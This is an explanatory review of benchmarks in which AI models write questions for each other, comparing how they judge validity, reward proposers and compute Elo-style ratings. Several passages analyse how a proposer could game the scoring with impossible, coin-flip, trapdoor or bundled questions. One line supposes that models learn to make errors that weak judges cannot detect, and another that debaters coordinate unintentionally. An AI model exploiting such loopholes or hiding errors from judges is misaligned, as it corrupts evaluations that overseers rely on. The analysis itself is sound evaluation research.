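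If a judge correctly upholds a claimed error, the answer contains that error, but an answer that survives may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that it has only withstood a particular set of critics and judges with a limited budget. They regard this as an advantage, because researchers can later run stronger critics on the same questions and update the results.

The two stages also differ in how well they protect against errors, because every other model checks a proposer's own answer, but only the proposer checks a solver's answer. If the proposer is too weak to spot a mistake, the mistake stands. A flawed answer can also survive if the critic misidentifies the flaw. For example, if a critic calls a proof circular when the real problem is a missing case, the judges must reject the criticism, and the solver wins even though the judges have identified its answer as wrong.

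To estimate how many wrong answers survived, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question, since at most one answer in a contradictory pair can be right. It found 160 contradictions among 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. Most of them involved weak models. GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's in nine of 62 comparisons, and the count was the same against each of DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Llama. Presumably these were mostly the same nine answers, which would mean that about one in seven of GPT-3.5's surviving answers was wrong.

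The four strongest models had only three contradictions in 1,570 pairs. Marro and colleagues suggest that the protocol lets through fewer wrong answers as models improve. That may be true, but models that shared a mistake wouldn't contradict each other either. Many of the questions also ask for a proof, and two proofs of the same true statement don't contradict each other even if one has a gap. The number of contradictions is therefore a lower limit on the number of flawed answers that survived.

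The method suits subjects where a short proof can usually show that an answer is wrong. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify, because one counterexample can disprove a general claim and one failed test can show that a program is faulty. Marro and colleagues also mention mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for things like auctions. They are more doubtful about ethics, creative writing and policy analysis, where people disagree about what counts as an error.

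Even in mathematics, some false claims have no short refutation. Suppose a model claimed to have proved the Collatz conjecture. A critic could refute the claim by listing the steps of a second cycle, if one exists. But the conjecture could also be false because the sequence from some starting number grows without limit. No finite list of steps would show that, so the critic would have to prove it or find the faulty step in the model's proof.

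### Does a judge have to be as able as the contestants?

One objection to both designs is that a model can't reliably judge questions it couldn't answer. If so, a benchmark for the strongest models needs a judge about as strong as they are, and the obvious candidates are the models being tested. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more generally that a model's ability at a task may affect whether its judgments on that task measure what they should. The evidence is mixed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) contrasts Tan and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between answering and judging ability, with Zeng and colleagues, who argue that the two don't necessarily go together.

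Xu and colleagues largely accept that the verifier needs to be strong, since they gave the job to one of their two best contestants. But they argue that the job is limited, because the verifier picks the right answer to a problem that has only one, rather than rating style or helpfulness, where model judges have the worst reputation. A different strong model nearly always picks the same answer.

This is a reasonable defense as long as no contestant is much better than the verifier. But if a new model solves a problem that every other model gets wrong, the verifier has to recognize one correct answer among many wrong ones. When the answer is just a number like 98, the verifier often can't do that without solving the problem itself. The new model would be most at risk of losing credit on the problems where it was ahead. Xu and colleagues could make the new model the verifier, but then the strongest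 contestant would again be judging its own answers. They suggest moving from final answers to proofs in future, which would give a verifier more to check.

Marro and colleagues reject the premise, arguing that judging a specific, well-documented claim takes much less ability than answering the question. They cite a theoretical result by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited computing power can settle a dispute between two stronger systems even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. This makes the approach credible in principle, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 can judge a debate about operator norms, and neither do the experiments, for the reasons above. Marro and colleagues also acknowledge that models might learn to make errors that limited judges can't detect, in which case the benchmark would give false assurance.

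The SepaRank paper, *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, argues for avoiding judges altogether. It objects that debate takes a lot of computation and may lead to unintended coordination between the models, and one of its design principles is that scoring shouldn't require anyone to rule on the answer. This removes the need for an able judge, but nobody finds out when the proposer's committed answer is wrong.

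## What should a proposer be rewarded for?

Besides a way to determine which answers are correct, a benchmark needs a rule for how much credit the proposer gets for each question. A question that every solver answers correctly should earn little. The right credit for a question that no solver can answer is less clear, and the main benchmarks score such questions very differently. Their rules for invalid questions also differ, and these rules can affect the final ranking more than the solvers' performance does.

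### Four reward rules

Suppose a group of solvers attempts a valid question and a share *s* of them answers it correctly.

The Token Games gives a proposer 1 point if its single opponent fails and 0 if the opponent succeeds, so the average reward against a random member of the group is 1 − *s*. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking also rewards the proposer when the opponent fails, but requires the proposer to find the mistake in the wrong answer.

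MathDuels rewards proposers for high average difficulty. Xu and colleagues estimate each problem's difficulty from all the solvers' results and rate each proposer by the mean difficulty of its problems. If the solvers were all equally able, a problem with solve rate *s* would have a difficulty relative to them of 400 × log₁₀((1 − *s*)/*s*) on MathDuels's chess-style scale.

A band reward gives the proposer the same score for every question that is neither too easy nor too hard. The simplest version gives 1 if some but not all solvers succeed, and 0 otherwise. This rule comes from methods for training models.

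A separation reward grows with the differences between the solvers. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents SepaRank, in which solvers give probabilities and the reward is based on the variance of those probabilities. If every solver is certain of its answer, the reward is 4*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of solvers that answer correctly.

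| Solvers who succeed | Stumping one opponent | Average difficulty | Band | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | highest possible | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | +382 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −382 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | lowest possible | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty formula gives infinity when nobody or everybody succeeds, so Xu and colleagues add a small correction that keeps the values finite.

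Stumping and average difficulty both give the most credit for a question that nobody solves, so without a good validity check, the best strategy would be to ask impossible questions. Average difficulty gives more weight to changes in the solve rate near the extremes. With 18 solvers, as in MathDuels, a proposer gains about 39 points by the formula above if eight solvers succeed instead of nine, but about 131 if one succeeds instead of two. Under the stumping rule, each change is worth an eighteenth of a point.

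A question that nobody solves doesn't help to tell the solvers apart, though, so it earns no separation reward. This reward depends on the number of pairs in which one solver succeeds and the other fails. With ten solvers, the maximum is 25 pairs (5 × 5), when five succeed and five fail. If only one succeeds, or only one fails, there are nine such pairs, so the reward is 9/25, which is the 0.36 in the table.

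A question can separate two solvers but rank them in the wrong order. A trick question that fools the five strongest solvers and none of the five weakest earns the same separation reward as a question that does the opposite. The separation reward also undervalues questions that show how far ahead the best model is. If one model is far ahead of nine others, the question that best reveals its lead is one that only it can answer. A proposer would get 0.9 for this question under the stumping rule but only 0.36 for separation, much less than for a question that half the models answer correctly.

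### What does an invalid question cost?

In The Token Games, an invalid puzzle gives the opponent one point, the same amount the proposer would have earned if the puzzle had been valid and the opponent had failed to solve it. Marro and colleagues don't penalize the proposer and let it use another of its five attempts.

MathDuels also drops ill-posed problems without a penalty. When the verifier corrects a proposer's answer and keeps the problem, the problem counts as no harder than the average of those the proposer answered correctly. This cap stops the proposer from raising its rating with a hard problem that it got wrong, but it doesn't penalize the wrong answer itself. Suppose a proposer answers 29 of its 30 problems correctly and their average difficulty is 1,300. If the remaining problem has a difficulty of 1,700, it counts as 1,300 and the proposer's rating stays at 1,300. If its difficulty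 is 1,000, it counts as 1,000 and the rating falls to 1,290, as it would have if the answer had been right.

If a benchmark drops invalid questions, a proposer can safely risk writing them. If only a third of a model's questions are valid, five independent attempts will still produce at least one valid question about 87% of the time. The model can therefore aim for questions that it may not be able to answer, which makes more work for whoever has to check them.

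The Token Games discourages such gambling, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Let *v* be the chance that a puzzle is valid and *p* the chance that the opponent solves it if it is. The proposer gains a point if the puzzle is valid and the opponent fails, which has a probability of *v*(1 − *p*). It gives a point away if the puzzle is invalid, which has a probability of 1 − *v*. Its expected net score per proposing round is therefore:

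*v*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *v*)

This is positive only if *v* is greater than 1/(2 − *p*). For example, if opponents solve 80% of a model's valid puzzles, more than five in six of its puzzles must be valid for its score to be positive. A model that always set a trivial puzzle, such as asking for a number equal to 1, would score zero. In the October 2026 version of Henniger and Poesia's experiment, the average over all 12,852 puzzles was −0.12. Only eight of the 18 entrants had a positive score, and the other ten would have scored higher as proposers by always setting trivial puzzles.

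Each entrant proposed 714 puzzles. Three of them show how much the penalty matters:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid puzzles that stumped the opponent | 273 | 13 | 68 |
| Invalid puzzles | 69 | 23 | 474 |
| Net points per proposing round | +0.29 | −0.01 | −0.57 |
| Share of opponents' valid puzzles solved | 97.6% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Match rating | 1445 | 1000 | 739 |

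Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote easy puzzles and almost always knew the answer. GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting wrote harder ones but got its own answer wrong two times out of three. As a result, Haiku has the higher match rating, even though low-effort GPT-5.5 solves far more of its opponents' puzzles. Low-effort GPT-5.5 presumably did little checking, since it produced only about an eighth as much text over the tournament as GPT-5.5 did at full strength.

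Low-effort GPT-5.5's advantage as a solver was too small to make up for its invalid puzzles. In an average duel, it was 1.6 points ahead in the rounds where it solved and 4.0 points behind in the rounds where it proposed. Haiku was about 0.1 points ahead as a solver and 0.1 behind as a proposer.

Haiku would still have the better proposer score if the penalty for invalid puzzles were much smaller. If each invalid puzzle lost the proposer *c* points instead of one, Haiku's total would be 13 − 23*c* and low-effort GPT-5.5's would be 68 − 474*c*, so Haiku's is higher whenever *c* is more than about an eighth.

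Without any penalty, the order would change substantially. If Henniger and Poesia dropped invalid puzzles and ranked proposers by the share of valid puzzles that stumped the opponent, low-effort GPT-5.5 would rise from 16th to fifth, with 28.3%, and Haiku would fall from ninth to 17th, with 1.9%. The three solvers that attempted the puzzles outside the duels produced results that support this order. Together they solved 96% of Haiku's valid puzzles and 58% of low-effort GPT-5.5's.

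Both rankings are reasonable, because they measure different things. Dropping invalid puzzles measures how hard a model's valid puzzles are, while penalizing them also measures whether the model can tell which of its own puzzles are valid. That ability matters if people will rely on the puzzles. But the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and since Henniger and Poesia didn't tell the models how scoring worked, a low score may reflect a model's default behavior more than poor handling of risk.

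### Why match ratings follow proposer ratings

Henniger and Poesia also calculate separate ratings for proposing and solving. The proposer ratings rank the models in the same order as the match ratings, except for two swaps between neighbors. Kendall's rank correlation between these two rankings, which is based on how many pairs of models they put in the same order, is 0.98.

The scoring makes this likely. Because solving a puzzle earns only a draw, every point comes from either an invalid puzzle or a valid one that stumps the solver. In 63% of the 5,711 rounds where somebody scored, an invalid puzzle decided the result before the solver had a turn.

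The entrants also differ more as proposers than as solvers. Without GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder, which did worst in both roles, net points per round range from −0.57 to +0.54 for proposing but only from −0.05 to +0.36 for solving. When all 18 entrants are ranked by net points as proposers, the top seven are in the same order as in the match ratings. Below that the two orders differ, partly because match ratings depend on how many duels an entrant won, not by how much.

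Proposers can still make more mistakes when their opponent is strong. GPT-5.4 faced 259 invalid puzzles and GPT-4o faced 103. If every proposer had made mistakes at the same rate against all its opponents, the numbers would have been about 210 and 182. Proposers apparently tried to write harder puzzles than they could manage against GPT-5.4, either because it kept solving their puzzles or because they had seen how hard its own puzzles were. This is better evidence that proposers react to their opponents than the general rise in difficulty over a duel is.

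### How SepaRank rewards disagreement

SepaRank has no penalty for invalid questions because it doesn't check for them. A proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each solver then gives a probability that the committed answer is yes. If *m* solvers give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and *p̄* is their mean, the proposer's reward is:

4 × [(*p*₁ − *p̄*)² + … + (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)²] / *m*

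The proposer's reward is four times the variance, so the highest possible reward is 1. Each solver gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability it gave for yes and the committed answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

Suppose five solvers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the committed answer is yes. The variance is 0.1, so the proposer earns 0.4. The solver that gave 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01, and the one that gave 0.1 has 0.81. If the committed answer had been no, those two solvers would have swapped scores, but the proposer would still have earned 0.4. Because the proposer's reward doesn't depend on its committed answer, it can commit to a false one without losing any reward.

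Han and colleagues combine the two roles into one score per model in each round. They calculate how many standard deviations the model's proposer reward is above or below that round's average, do the same for its Brier score with the sign reversed, and take the mean of the two numbers. They set a minimum standard deviation so that tiny differences don't produce large scores. A model's total over all rounds determines its rank.

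A trivial question is safe in The Token Games but risky here, because scores are relative. It earns a raw reward of zero, which is below average if any other proposer gets its solvers to disagree.

#### Coin flips and trapdoors

Asking for probabilities protects solvers from questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. Suppose a proposer flips a coin and asks whether it landed heads. If solvers could only answer yes or no, they would have to guess, and their disagreement would look like a difference in ability. Five solvers guessing independently would earn the proposer 0.8 on average.

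If yes and no are equally likely, a solver that can give a probability does best to answer ½. Its expected Brier score for an answer of *p* is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which simplifies to ¼ + (*p* − ½)² and is lowest when *p* is ½. If every solver works this out, they all give the same answer, the variance is zero, and the proposer gets nothing.

The same argument applies to trapdoor questions, which are easy to build from the answer but very hard to answer from the question alone. A proposer could multiply two very large secret primes, reveal only the product, and ask whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The proposer knows the answer, but a solver that can't factor the product should answer ½. In The Token Games, by contrast, a puzzle that asks for the factors could stump an opponent and earn a full point.

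This defense works only if solvers answer close to 0.5 when they have no basis for a better estimate. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side of 0.5 40% of the time while remaining confident. Its average Brier score was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. If four solvers answer 0.5 to the coin question and a fifth answers 0.95, the proposer earns 0.13 for a question that tests only whether solvers answer 0.5 when they are guessing.

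#### Joining small questions

A proposer can also raise the variance by combining many small questions into one. Suppose solver A gives each of 40 unrelated statements a probability of 99%, and solver B gives each 95%. With just these two solvers, a question about one statement earns the proposer 0.0016. If the proposer instead asks whether all 40 are true, A's probability falls to 67% and B's to 13%, and the reward rises to 0.29.

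Asking whether all the statements are true increases the spread only up to a point. In this example, the best number is about 40 statements, because with many more, both probabilities approach zero and the reward shrinks again. Han and colleagues are therefore not quite right to suggest that joining questions this way can turn any small difference in confidence into nearly the largest possible spread. The proposer could get close to that spread by instead asking whether more than 97% of a thousand such statements are true. A would consider this almost certain and B almost impossible, provided they treat the statements as independent.

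Han and colleagues are inclined to accept such questions, since getting every part right can take more knowledge and reasoning. That is partly fair, but they allowed a proposer up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of output and a solver only 8,192. A long enough question may therefore test how much work a solver can fit within its limit more than how well it reasons.

#### Aiming at the strongest models

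A proposer can earn a good separation reward without telling the best models apart, because it is usually easier to separate strong models from weak ones. To address this, Han and colleagues choose solvers at random but, every five rounds, raise the chances of models that have scored well and lower those of models that have scored badly, though never to zero.

Over time, more of the solvers come from the top of the field. A question that every strong model gets right and every weak model gets wrong then earns the proposer less and less, because fewer of the solvers are weak. The proposer has to write a question that some strong models get right and others get wrong. One drawback is that the reward depends partly on luck, since two proposers in the same round can face different groups of solvers, one easier to split than the other.

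They also propose a version that they say is useful when new models keep joining. Two proposers would each put a question to the same group of solvers, and the proposer whose question caused the greater spread would win the round. This would remove that source of luck and avoid rerunning the whole tournament for every new model.

#### The 11-model experiment

Han and colleagues tested SepaRank in July 2026 on 11 models from five providers. They ran two kinds of games, ten of each, with 20 rounds per game. In each round, every model proposed one question and five of the others answered it, which made 2,200 questions for each kind of game. To save money, they set all models to their lowest reasoning level, and no model could use tools.

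In one kind of game, the proposer wrote a short Python program that returns 0 or 1, and solvers had to predict which value the proposer had committed to. GPT-5.5, for instance, used Python's NaN ("not a number") value. NaN isn't equal to itself, but a list containing it is equal to itself, because Python first checks whether the items are the same object. A solver that applies only the first rule will predict the wrong result.

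In the other kind of game, the proposer could ask any yes-or-no question in ordinary language. One question was whether France shares a land border with Brazil, which it does through French Guiana. Another was whether the 1,000th decimal digit of pi is odd. GPT-5.4 nano replied that it couldn't reliably recall the digit and gave a probability of about 0.5. Other solvers could do better because they had memorized the digit, which is 9.

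GPT-5.5 won the program games with a total of +12.9, averaging about 0.65 standard deviations above the field per round. GPT-5.4 followed with +9.7 and Qwen3.7-Max with +3.3, and GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9. In the ordinary-language games, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 again took the top two places, but the gap between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

The proposer's reward can change a model's overall rank. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-best Brier score in the program games but came fifth overall because its average proposer reward was only 0.086. Of its programs, 92% contained comments and 70% explained the calculation step by step. Such explanations are good programming practice, but here they helped the solvers agree, which lowers the separation reward. Han and colleagues call this style cooperative, but a low separation reward could reflect either this style or an inability to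 write difficult programs.

The low reasoning settings also limit what the ranking can show. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, and Han and colleagues suspect the settings were the cause, since both models did better in a further run with reasoning enabled.

### Writing a question between two models

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces separation to its simplest case. It gives a proposer two solvers and asks it for a mathematics question that exactly one of them, no matter which, will answer correctly. The solvers are always solvers, and only the proposer gets a score.

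The proposer is scored against two solvers because a target based on only one is too easy to hit. If the proposer only has to stump a solver, it can ask something impossibly hard, and if it only has to let the solver succeed, it can ask something trivial. With two solvers, it has to write a question whose difficulty falls between their abilities, which requires judging how hard the question is.

The proposer first gives both solvers four trial questions and sees short summaries of their answers. It then writes the final question, which both solvers attempt. The proposer doesn't commit to an answer, so Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the question three times. If its answers disagree, the proposer gets no credit. Such disagreements occurred in less than 1% of sessions for every proposer.

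Pratt and colleagues used 20 solvers, which form 190 pairs, and gave each proposer ten sessions with every pair. The solvers were 17 small and medium-sized open models and three of Google's Gemini Flash models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate of the five proposers, at 44.9%, followed by Qwen3.5-27B at 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B at 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 25.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large. It did worst when both were among the larger models, often writing questions that both could answer.

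A proposer could score roughly 50% through its solvers' guesswork, although Pratt and colleagues take the scores below 50% as a sign that there is plenty of room for improvement. If two solvers guess independently at a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them will be right half the time. A proposer allowed to ask such questions would only need ones that are too hard for both solvers but easy enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer consistently. SepaRank guards against this by using probabilities, whereas Ask-E counts a lucky guess as a difference in ability.

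### Why a good training reward may rank models badly

Band rewards come from research on training, where a model improves by answering questions that it or a copy of it wrote. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had one model play both roles. For arithmetic and algebra, the model answered each of its questions several times, and the most common answer was treated as correct. The proposer got a reward of 1 unless the answers were all the same, a sign that the question was too easy, or all different, a sign that it was too hard. For programming, the proposer wrote five tests along with the task and got the reward if the solver's program passed some but not all of them.

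Training this way raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. PasoDoble, another training method from 2025, also rewards a proposer for valid questions near the limit of what its solver can do.

A training reward has to encourage the proposer to write questions that the current solver can learn from. The solver can't learn from questions it always gets wrong, because there is no success to reinforce, or from questions it always gets right, because it has already mastered them. A band reward keeps the questions between these extremes, and the band moves up in difficulty as the solver improves.

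The moving band is a problem for ranking proposers because each one faces a different solver. A weak model can earn the full reward with three-digit sums that it sometimes gets wrong, and a strong model can earn the same reward with olympiad problems. Giving all proposers the same solvers would fix this, but a question that 10% of solvers answer correctly would still earn the same reward as one that half of them do.

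The majority vote is another shortcut that suits training better than ranking. Chen and colleagues use it because they have no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's when both come from the same model. An occasional wrong majority answer may do little harm in training if most of the signal is sound, but in a ranking it would deny credit to any solver that was right when the others were wrong.

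Pratt and colleagues use Ask-E for both testing and training, with a different reward for each. In the test, a question counts only if exactly one of the two solvers succeeds. In training, the proposer gets 1 for such a question, 0.2 if both solvers succeed and −0.2 if both fail. They found that favoring questions that are too easy over ones that are too hard helped, possibly because unclear questions tend to look too hard. They also add a bonus for variety and a small penalty for formatting mistakes.

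Training Qwen3.5-4B this way raised its success rate at writing questions. Its average accuracy at answering questions rose by about one to three percentage points on three mathematics tests and fell by 0.7 points on a fourth. The reward may therefore be useful for training, but it could rank proposers in the wrong order. Suppose model A writes a separating question 20% of the time and one that is too easy the other 80%. Model B separates the solvers 35% of the time and otherwise writes questions that are too hard. B is better at separating the solvers, but A's average training reward is 0.36 and B's is 0.22.

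## How are results turned into ratings?

The simplest way to rank models is to add up their points. That is fair if every model has met the same opponents equally often, but otherwise a model can look good because it had easy opponents. The Token Games, MathDuels and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking fit a statistical model to their results to correct for this. SepaRank instead adds up scores measured relative to each round's average.

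### From wins to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each contestant one rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a contestant rated *d* points above its opponent wins with a probability of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On the Elo scale, two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one.

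Suppose model A plays ten matches against model B, with 6 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. If a draw counts as half a win, A has scored 7 out of 10, which is odds of 7 to 3. These odds correspond to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(7/3), or about 147 points. If B then does equally well against C, C's rating is another 147 points lower. A's expected score against C is then 84%, even though the two have never played each other.

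With more contestants, no set of ratings fits every result exactly, so a program finds the ratings that make the actual results most likely. At the best fit, each contestant's predicted total score equals its real one. If every pair has met equally often, the ratings put the contestants in the same order as their total scores and add only how far apart they are. Chess federations instead update ratings after each game, which makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature, fits a Bradley-Terry model to avoid this dependence.

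One check on published ratings is whether the totals they predict match the real ones, and the first ratings from The Token Games fail it. In February 2026, Henniger and Poesia gave GPT-5.2 the lowest rating of their ten models, 886. Together, the ten ratings predict that GPT-5.2 would score about 6.3 from its 18 duels. But 88 of its 90 puzzles were invalid, so it gave away five points in at least 16 duels. It could at best draw those duels, and only if all five of its opponent's puzzles were invalid. Its opponents wrote just 33 invalid puzzles against it, so its total score was at most 4. The published ratings therefore can't be the best fit. GPT-5.2 should have been further behind, though the order of the models may still be right. Perhaps the program stopped searching too early.

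### What a match result leaves out

Henniger and Poesia apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole duels, so their October 2026 ratings rest on 918 results, although the models played 12,852 rounds. A duel that ends 1–0 counts as much as one that ends 7–0, and the result doesn't record whether the winner stumped its opponent or just received points for invalid puzzles.

Turning 14 rounds into one result also magnifies small advantages. Suppose A gains a point in 30% of rounds, B gains one in 20%, and the rest are draws. A's average lead at the end of a duel is only 1.4 points, but A would score about 70% over many duels, which again means a rating gap of roughly 147 points. If duels had 56 rounds, A would score about 86%, and the rating gap would be about 310 points. The rating gap therefore depends on the length of the duels as well as on the models.

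Using whole duels can still be justified. Proposers see what happened in earlier rounds, so the rounds of a duel aren't independent, and treating each as separate evidence would make the ratings look more certain than they are. The separate proposer and solver ratings also recover some of the detail that whole-duel results leave out.

### Rating solvers and problems on one scale

MathDuels keeps every individual result by treating each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem, which the solver wins by answering correctly. The method is the Rasch model from educational testing, which uses the same formula with the problem's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. Xu and colleagues fit the model to 10,062 attempts, 18 for each of the 559 valid problems.

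GPT-5.4, for example, has a solver rating of 2268. A problem rated 1624 is 644 points lower, so the model's chance of solving it is 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.61)), or about 98%. Its chance of solving a problem rated 2268 would be 50%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's proposer rating, which is the average difficulty of its problems, is also 1624, but GPT-5.4's expected success rate on them is below 98% because their difficulty varies. A problem 600 points easier than the average raises GPT-5.4's chance from 98% to nearly 100%, while one 600 points harder lowers it to 56%. The other 18 models' ratings imply that they would solve 72% of Gemini's problems on average if every problem were rated exactly 1624, but they actually solved 62.9%. Part of the difference may come from the cap that MathDuels puts on problems whose proposer got its own answer wrong, which can lower a proposer's rating without making the problems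 any easier.

In the Rasch model, two solvers that attempt the same problems and get the same number right receive the same rating, whichever problems they solved. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe a correct answer to a hard problem as more informative about a solver than a correct answer to an easy one. The Rasch model does correct for the problems each solver skips. Gemini does not attempt its own problems, which are the hardest in the tournament, so its raw accuracy would overstate its ability.

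### Splitting difficulty between proposer and question

Marro and colleagues use the same formula but split each question's difficulty into the proposer's general strength and how much harder or easier the question is than that proposer's usual level. If the proposer's strength is 1,500 and the question is 100 points harder than usual, its difficulty is 1,600. A solver rated 1,700 has a 64% chance of answering it correctly.

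MathDuels estimates each problem's difficulty separately, then averages the results. Marro and colleagues' itemised model also estimates the proposer's strength as part of the fit, and assumes that its questions cluster around that strength. This helps when there is little data. Each question in their experiment has only seven solvers, and if all seven succeed, it was clearly easy, but their answers don't show how easy. The itemised model therefore also uses the proposer's other questions. If those were hard, it rates this one as only somewhat easier than them, and if they were trivial too, it gives this one a much lower difficulty.

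The drawback is that the result depends on an assumption about how much the difficulty of one proposer's questions varies. Marro and colleagues set this spread to about 174 Elo points, a value they describe as arbitrary. They estimate the spread between proposers from the data, at about 1,000 points. If the true spread among one proposer's questions is much larger than 174 points, the statistical model may attribute too much of a question's difficulty to its proposer.

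Assumptions of this kind matter more when the results are lopsided. In 30 of the 56 proposer-solver pairs, the solver won either every time or never. No question from the four weaker models stumped any of the four stronger ones. Such results show that there is a gap but not how wide it is, so the distance between the two groups' ratings depends partly on the assumed spreads.

The top of the solver ranking shows why it is worth adjusting for who wrote the questions. The four stronger models failed only 19 times on each other's questions. GPT-5.2 failed twice but ranks third, behind DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale with four failures and Claude Opus 4.5 with six. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for 15 of the 19 failures and didn't have to answer them, so ranking by number of failures would have given it an unfair advantage. Even after the adjustment, 19 failures are too few to rank the four models reliably.

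### Which choices change the ranking?

Only differences between ratings matter, so researchers have to choose a starting point for the scale. One way is to fix the rating of one model, called an anchor. The Token Games gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a rating of 1000 because its name comes first alphabetically, and MathDuels gives Grok 4.1 Fast a solver rating of 1500. Marro and colleagues instead center the scale on the average solver. None of these choices affects the order of the models. *What Wins a Vote?*, a 2026 analysis of votes on a French chatbot-comparison site, notes that centering its ratings on 1000 leaves every prediction unchanged and that the factor of 400 is also only a convention.

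How draws are counted affects the ratings and can change the ranking. In the example with 6 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, ignoring the draws would raise the score from 70% to 75% and the gap from 147 to 191 points. If a cautious model wins 3 matches and draws 7, and a bolder one wins 7 and loses 3 against the same opponents, the bolder model leads by 70% to 65% when draws count as half a win. When draws are ignored, the cautious model leads by 100% to 70%.

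MathDuels has no draws, but about 39% of its valid problems are ones that every solver gets right. Xu and colleagues keep the difficulty of these problems finite with a penalty that grows with the square of the difficulty's distance from the middle of the scale. They call the penalty mild but don't give its size, which affects proposers' ratings. Suppose every solver gets 15 of one proposer's 30 problems right, and 6 of another's 30. A weaker penalty that moved all such problems down by 200 points would lower the first proposer's rating by 100 points and the second's by 40.

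The remaining choice is how to combine the two roles. Xu and colleagues give each a weight of one half, which produced this leaderboard in April 2026 ("low" marks a low reasoning setting):

| Model | Solver | Proposer | Overall | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1856–2000 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 1798–1975 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 1675–1807 | 2–6 |
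| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 | 1622–1740 | 3–8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1944 | 1401 | 1673 | 1620–1732 | 3–8 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 1958 | 1315 | 1637 | 1579–1699 | 3–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1932 | 1254 | 1593 | 1533–1658 | 4–12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1922 | 1218 | 1570 | 1516–1628 | 4–12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1972 | 1123 | 1548 | 1496–1606 | 6–12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1925 | 1158 | 1542 | 1484–1603 | 6–13 |
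| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 1797 | 1208 | 1503 | 1452–1555 | 7–14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 1443–1534 | 7–14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1826 | 1072 | 1449 | 1408–1492 | 10–15 |
| GLM-5 | 1781 | 1095 | 1438 | 1397–1482 | 11–15 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1622 | 1122 | 1372 | 1324–1426 | 13–18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1500 | 1169 | 1335 | 1292–1386 | 15–19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 1568 | 1091 | 1329 | 1287–1374 | 15–19 |
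| Step 3.5 Flash | 1624 | 1032 | 1328 | 1290–1370 | 15–19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 1178–1303 | 16–19 |

The overall rating weights the two roles equally, but a typical difference between solvers moves it more than a typical difference between proposers because solver ratings are more spread out. Solver ratings span about 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of about 240, while proposer ratings span about 600, with a standard deviation of about 160. If the two roles had the same spread, only two pairs of neighbors in the ranking would swap places: Gemini 3 Flash would pass Claude Opus 4.6, and Kimi K2.5 would pass Qwen 3.5.

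Including the proposer role at all makes a bigger difference. GPT-5.4 is the best solver, 54 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini is 151 points ahead of GPT-5.4 as a proposer and so comes first overall. GPT-5.4 would come first only if solving counted for at least 74% of the total. Grok 4.20 drops from seventh as a solver to 12th overall because it has the lowest proposer rating.

### How certain are the places?

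The intervals in the table come from a method called the bootstrap, which estimates how much the ratings would change if the models had written a different batch of problems. A program randomly draws as many problems from each proposer's set as the set contains, allowing repeats, so some problems appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every rating. Xu and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval.

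Marro and colleagues' program draws whole questions at random, each with all its answers. If it drew individual answers instead, seven solvers' failures on one unusually hard question would count as seven independent pieces of evidence, and the intervals would be too narrow.

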